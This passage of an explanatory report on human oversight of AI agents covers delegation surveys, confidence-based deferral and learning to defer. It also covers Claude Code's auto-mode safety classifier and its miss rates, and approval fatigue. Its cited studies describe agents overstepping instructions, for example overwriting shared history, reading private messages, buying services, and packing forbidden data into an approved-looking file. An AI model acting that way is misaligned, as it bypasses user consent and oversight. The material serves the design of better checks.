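This plan works only if the office has enough officers. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea of a "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, to human oversight of AI agents. If the program recommends 400 stops a week and a proper check takes 15 minutes, the office needs 100 hours of officers' time, or nearly three full-time staff. With only one officer, it would have to hire more people or consider fewer stops. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that rigorous monitoring can make AI more expensive than a human for critical tasks, so any comparison of the two should include the cost of the checks from the start.

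### What people are willing to delegate

A designer could also ask people which tasks they want to hand over. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, began this line of research with a survey of Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each respondent considered one of 100 tasks, from jury duty to scheduling a meeting, and chose whether to do it without AI, lead with AI help, let the AI lead, or leave it to the AI entirely.

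Across 992 usable answers, people did not on average prefer full automation for any task. Their preference for automation correlated most strongly with trust in the AI's ability, at 0.52 when they imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined giving it to someone else. Perceived risk had no significant correlation with their choice after correction for the number of tests.

Respondents hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.06 for tasks they would do themselves and 0.17 for tasks they would give to someone else. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner were among the most contentious tasks. Each task received about five answers, so the average for a single task is a poor guide for a designer.

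Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked similar questions about AI agents in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI. Each participant considered one scenario from each of nine areas of life and rated how much of the task an agent should do if it could do all of it. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average ratings ranged from 1.51 for mental health to 2.40 for travel. Participants wanted to hand over the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%.

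Trust again had the strongest association with wanting more automation, and wanting the AI to take the lead had the second strongest. People also wanted more automation if they had used AI for the task before or expected to save money, and less if they worried that their lives would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy and the effect on other people's well-being made no separate difference.

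Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which an agent does much of the work but a human stays involved or keeps the final say. About a quarter of the written answers (25.6%) expressed a wish for both help and independent action, but only 8.8% explicitly mentioned approving, choosing or overruling what the AI does. Some people may have taken their own control for granted, because the question was about how the AI should do the task. Even so, the answers are better evidence that people want to share the work than that many want the final say.

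### What people do with an agent

Surveys about imagined agents may not predict how people treat real ones. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send emails. The students completed five tasks with invented documents and rated each task on scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Stakes | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
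|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the right file to submit for a grade | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students cared more about the email than about the graded assignment, though the assignment had higher stakes. The agent sent the email without showing it to them first. For the assignment, it only named a file, which they could check before submitting. Pochampally and colleagues attribute the difference to the email being irreversible and visible to someone else. They acknowledge that they can't separate these causes, because the tasks differed in several ways. The students also rated the email task as less successful than the others, which may have lowered their trust.

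The students' reaction is called "delegation regret", which means that people accept that the agent did the job competently but wish it had asked before acting. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, and still thought it should have stopped for a review. So an instruction is weak evidence that the user has considered the last step.

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, recorded what people did instead of asking what they wanted. Seventy-three undergraduates carried out 16 tasks in a web application for managing posts and users. Fifty had an AI assistant, and half of those were told to rely on it as much as possible. Participants with the assistant sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task, both for deleting records and for reading them. If people hold back from delegating risky actions, they should have used it less for deleting.

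Differences between people were much larger, accounting for about half of the variation in use of the assistant. Some participants hardly used it even when told to rely on it. Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive because counting messages does not show whether people worded their requests more carefully when deleting something. The participants also had little to lose, since they were deleting records in an experiment on the researchers' instructions.

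The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In both, students handed over a step that nobody could easily undo. They expressed a wish for control when researchers asked about it, which in the email study was after the agent had acted. A designer who relies on users to avoid risky delegation is therefore taking a chance. Dizon and colleagues recommend building protection into the agent's procedure, with previews, confirmation steps and reversible actions. This advice is sensible even if their finding about risk is wrong, because checking a preview is little trouble compared with dealing with an email sent to the wrong person.

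### Whether preference should count

Preference should carry the most weight when people delegate their own affairs. A father who enjoys reading bedtime stories has a good reason to keep doing it, even if a machine reads better. If he would rather let an agent book his holiday and accept the occasional bad hotel, other people have little reason to object.

A worker's preference should carry less weight when someone else bears the loss. An overworked officer may want to hand all her files to a program, but her wish is no guide to how many wrongful stops the tenants should tolerate. The rubric of Irons and colleagues gives a task 4 points if workers find it meaningful, two-thirds as many as it gives for high stakes. Meaningfulness is a fair consideration in designing a job, but it should not offset a danger to the public or make a task look dangerous when it isn't.

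Preferences also depend heavily on trust, and people may trust a system for bad reasons. If a designer has already measured how often the program is wrong, users' trust adds no evidence of its accuracy. If that trust is misplaced, counting their preference would carry the mistake into the rating. The tenants' preferences can still matter because they may want a chance to explain themselves, which an error rate doesn't measure.

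A workable rule is to let users' preferences add human involvement but not remove it where other people are at risk. Pochampally and colleagues suggest settings for each type of action, such as always asking before sending an email and never asking before searching files. An officer could use such settings to review more cases than the office requires, but not to switch off the check on stopped allowances. The office would still have to monitor whether the extra checks reduced errors, since unnecessary human review can make decisions worse.

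### When to rate a task again

A rating applies to a particular system in a particular setting, so it can become outdated when either changes. One NZ's marketing teams first used agents to write content, which people could correct before anyone else saw it. The teams are now developing agents that run whole campaigns by themselves. MIT CISR notes that this moves the work from low risk to high risk. A designer who had rated "marketing" only at the start would have approved the campaign agents without assessing them.

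Tomašev and colleagues argue that the amount of oversight should change with the task. They draw on contingency theory, which holds that no way of organising work is best in all conditions. A benefits office could rate a task again whenever the supplier updates the model, the agent gains a new power such as sending letters, the rules on allowances change, or a random sample of files shows more errors than the office allowed for. It could also set a review date in case changes are too gradual to trigger a new rating.

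The designer should write down why each decision is reserved for humans, because a reservation based on accuracy may no longer be needed once the program improves, while one based on who has the right to decide still applies. The office should also be ready to take work back if a program that once handled allowances well starts to fail. Officers must still know how to decide claims when that happens, so the office must plan how to keep their skills in use before it automates the task.

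## How can a system recognise single cases to hand to a person?

A rating covers a whole task, but the cases within a task differ. Under the plan in the last section, an officer reviews every allowance that the program would stop. Many of those tenants may have written in to say they have found a job, so she would spend much of her week on cases that nobody disputes. She would never see the thousands of allowances that the program continues on its own, even if one were going into the account of a violent husband whom the tenant has left.

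Under deferral, the system decides most cases and hands the rest to a person. The oldest way to pick those cases is to choose the ones where the system has low confidence in its answer.

### Chow's rule

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a program that sorts things into categories should decline to answer. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state the rule in its modern form. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and handing the case over costs c, which is less than one half. Given the facts x, the program should hand the case over when

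max_y P(y|x) ≤ 1 − c,

where P(y|x) is the probability that y is the right answer, so the left side is the probability of the likeliest answer. If the program gives that answer, its expected cost is 1 minus that probability. Once this reaches c, handing the case over costs no more than answering.

With c at 0.2, a benefits program would classify a tenant's deposits as wages if the probability that they were wages was above 80%, as not wages if it was below 20%, and hand the case to a person if it was in between. The decision is the same at 88% as at 96%, so Charoenphakdee and colleagues avoid estimating the probability at all. They train one classifier to answer "wages" only above 80% and another to answer "wages" above 20%, and hand over the cases on which the two disagree.

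Chow's rule is the expected-loss rule applied to one case at a time, so c, the loss from handing a case to a person, has to include the person's mistakes as well as their time.

### A thousand cases

Suppose an office has 1,000 cases. The machine errs in 1% of 800 easy cases, 10% of 150 harder ones and 30% of the hardest 50. People err in 5% of all cases. If their time costs nothing, c is 0.05, and the machine should keep only the cases where its confidence is above 95%.

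| Arrangement | Machine's errors | People's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine decides everything | 8 + 15 + 15 | 0 | 38 |
| People decide everything | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| People decide the 200 harder cases | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| The same, but the machine is wrongly confident about the worst 50 and keeps them | 8 + 15 | 7.5 | 30.5 |

Deferring cases to people more than halves the machine's errors, even though people are less accurate than the machine on average. Most of that gain disappears if the machine is wrongly confident about 5% of the cases.

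The rule therefore depends on calibration. A program is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right in 90% of the cases to which it gives 90% confidence. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed the probabilities are fully known, which is rare in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule is no longer the best if the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each category. Modern neural networks make the problem worse because their probabilities are often unreliable. Tomašev and colleagues add that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong.

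Misplaced confidence can be hard to notice. If the machine in the example also reports 99% confidence in the worst 50 cases, it keeps 850 cases and makes 23 mistakes, an error rate of 2.7% instead of 1%. An office that checked 100 of those cases at random would expect to find about three errors instead of one, and chance could easily explain the difference.

Good calibration is not enough either. A program that makes 38 errors in 1,000 cases would be perfectly calibrated if it assigned 96.2% confidence to every case. But it would hand none of them to a person, because its confidence would be the same for easy and hard cases.

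### Learning to defer

Chow's rule also treats every case as equally difficult for the person. Suppose the officers still err in 5% of the 1,000 cases overall, but in 2.75% of the 800 easy ones, 12% of the 150 and 20% of the worst 50. Handing over all 200 harder cases would then leave 8 + 18 + 10 = 36 errors. Handing over only the worst 50 would leave 8 + 15 + 10 = 33, because the machine makes 15 errors on the other 150 and the officers would make 18.

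A method called learning to defer chooses which cases to hand over by estimating how well the person would do on each one. Madras and colleagues introduced it in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag criticise that version because the model cannot adapt to the person's strengths, and propose a different way to train it.

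The inputs are past cases, each with its facts, the right answer and the person's decision. The person may have known things the program did not, such as what the tenant's sister said on the phone. The training objective counts an error whenever the program keeps a case and gets it wrong, or hands it over and the person gets it wrong. The fewest errors result from handing a case over when

max_y P(y|x) ≤ P(the person is right|x).

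If the program is 70% sure the deposits are wages, and officers get such cases right 95% of the time, it should hand the case to an officer. If officers get only 60% right, it should keep the case, although Chow's rule with a c of 0.2 would hand it over.

A computer can't easily minimise that count of errors, so Mozannar and Sontag instead add "hand over" to the list of possible answers and train the model to divide 100% among them. The training always rewards the right answer, and also rewards handing over in cases where the person was right. After ideal training, the shares are proportional to the probability of each answer and, for handing over, to the person's chance of being right. If the probabilities are 70% for wages and 30% for loans, and the officer has a 95% chance of being right, the shares are 36%, 15% and 49%, so the model hands the case over.

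A program can learn to decide and to defer at the same time, or it can be trained alone, with each case then going to whichever of the program and the officer is estimated to be more reliable. The second method is simpler, but Mozannar and Sontag show that it can fail if the program is too simple to handle every kind of case. Trained on salaried and self-employed tenants together, such a program might settle on a compromise that suits neither group. If the officers are excellent with self-employed tenants, the program should leave those tenants to them and learn to judge the salaried ones well, which it can do only with the first method.

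Later work has extended the theory. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) reports that Mozannar and Sontag's training method may fail to find an error-free model even when the limited family of models a designer allows contains one. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers systems that choose among several experts, who may be people or other models. It also covers adding deferral to an already trained predictor. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), whose main guarantee is mathematical, estimates each expert's reliability separately, so an office could learn that one officer is good with the self-employed and another with family loans.

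An office using this method would also face practical problems. It needs past cases with known correct answers, which a benefits office often lacks. The officers' accuracy may also change once the system is running, because they would see mostly difficult files, get more tired and lose the easy cases that used to raise their average. The old estimates of their accuracy would then be out of date. The method also hands over every case it predicts officers would decide better, whether or not the office has enough officers to read them.

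### Deferral by language models and agents

Confidence has so far been a weak guide to when a language model should defer. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues described earlier, sending questions to people according to confidence raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Agents need to defer on actions as well as answers, and some developers now use a second model to decide which actions should go ahead.

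The best-documented example is Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes software. It used to ask the user before running most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many users. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an earlier version works:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo.
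2. A fast filter checks every other action and blocks it when in doubt.
3. If the filter objects, the checking model reasons about the action at greater length and either confirms the block or lifts it.
4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the full process blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. On 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had asked for, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

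In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic has not found a change to the instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study which found that Claude Code pauses to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. In 35% of these pauses it offered a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked about a vague request, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. These figures show that an agent can ask useful kinds of questions, but they don't measure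 how often it failed to ask when it should have.

### What confidence cannot detect

A case may still need a person even when a program is 99% sure of the facts and right about them. Even if the woman's deposits were certainly wages, the office may face a hard choice between protecting her home and saving public money. As Wang argued, a program built to optimise can't detect such a choice by measuring its own uncertainty.

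A program's confidence score also cannot show that the data leaves someone out. If the sister's children stay at the flat on weekdays and no record mentions them, the omission will not lower the score.

A program's confidence can be misleading if its goal is badly framed. A program trained to find unreported income will be most confident about tenants whose extra income is most obvious, including some whom a housing agency has good reason to keep housed. Learning to defer doesn't correct this, because it scores the program and the officers against the same recorded answers. If those answers reflect the wrong goal, an officer who rightly departs from it will look unreliable, and the system will learn to send her fewer such cases.

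Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a worker carries out without thinking about them. They argue that current AI models have a broad zone because they comply with any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so small errors can pass unchallenged down a chain of agents. They want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous and to query it or ask a person, but they propose this as a goal for designers and do not test a way to achieve it.

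### Triggers other than confidence

A designer can write rules that send a case to a person because of what it contains. A benefits program might have to refer any file with an unread letter, a recent report of domestic violence or a tenant in hospital, even when its confidence about the deposits is high. Claude Code's default settings include more than twenty rules of this kind, including ones on deleting stored data, switching off security logs and sending private information elsewhere.

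Such a rule works only if somebody foresees the danger and the system recognises that the rule applies. Yan (2026) tested the second condition in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* by having a language model sort software tools by what they do, such as deleting things or spending money. When Yan simulated rules that banned each type of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Referring the model's low-confidence answers to the user reduced this to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools interrupted from 4% to 7%. Only 3 of 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, so the system did not refer most of its mistakes to the user.

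To detect value conflicts, the office could use the ensemble test described earlier, which flags a case when models with different acceptable weights disagree. To learn about people and facts missing from the record, it could add a free-text field to its form, as German tax returns do. The tenant could use it to mention her sister's children. The office has to invite such comments before it stops the money, because few people appeal afterwards. Tenants who are ill, frightened or unable to read the letter may still not reply, so the office can't treat silence as a sign that a case is simple.

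For agents, the simplest trigger is a step that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. If agents asked for consent only at those steps, people could have few requests to read. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of the Anthropic study, reports that 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible. Most of the actions in the study came from software work, where people can usually restore an earlier version, so the share may be higher in a benefits office.

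### How often people approve an agent's requests

Mandatory approval protects people only if they read what they approve. Anthropic's engineers reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them altogether.

An approval rate, like an officer's override rate, means little unless somebody knows which requests were dangerous. A test with planted dangerous requests is more informative, and Anthropic commissioned one with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused these commands 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of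 those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers refused only six commands that auto mode let through. Requiring both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, so in this test, having a person approve every command added almost no protection beyond auto mode.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can work with fewer interruptions, and the testers weren't risking projects of their own. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. But other evidence also points to fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

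Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A system that uses past approvals to decide when to stop asking may stop only because people were approving requests without reading them.

People can approve actions that overstep their instructions even when a system refers the right cases to them. In Yan's main experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. In one group, a model decided which actions to refer. It referred ten, including all seven that overstepped, but people approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% among people who had to decide on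 all 18 actions.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Of the people the model asked, 84% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 30% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counts both as failures because nobody had requested them, although a user might be glad of the phone call.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. An "ask" rule postpones the decision to a moment when the user may be busy, so an office that already knows it would never permit an action should forbid it in advance.

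### What an approval request should show

People may also approve a harmful action because the request looks harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the instruction.

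They compared four kinds of request with 80 volunteers, who each judged six harmful and six harmless actions.

| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
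| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the combined effect may have helped further, but that difference could be due to chance. Even with the best request, people let almost a quarter of the harmful actions through, and that request took twice as long to read as the short description. People who received a hundred such requests a day from an agent would soon tire in the same way, so detailed requests are practical only if a trigger first limits their number.

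The system behind these requests keeps its own record of where each file came from, so it doesn't rely on the agent's account. Its verdict is "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". "Unknown" means the record is incomplete, and the cautious version of the system blocks the action in that case too. A benefits office could use the "unknown" verdict when a tenant's payroll record is missing. The program would keep paying her and send the officer a request with the text of the rule, a list of the three deposits, a warning that she will probably lose her flat, and the name of the missing record.
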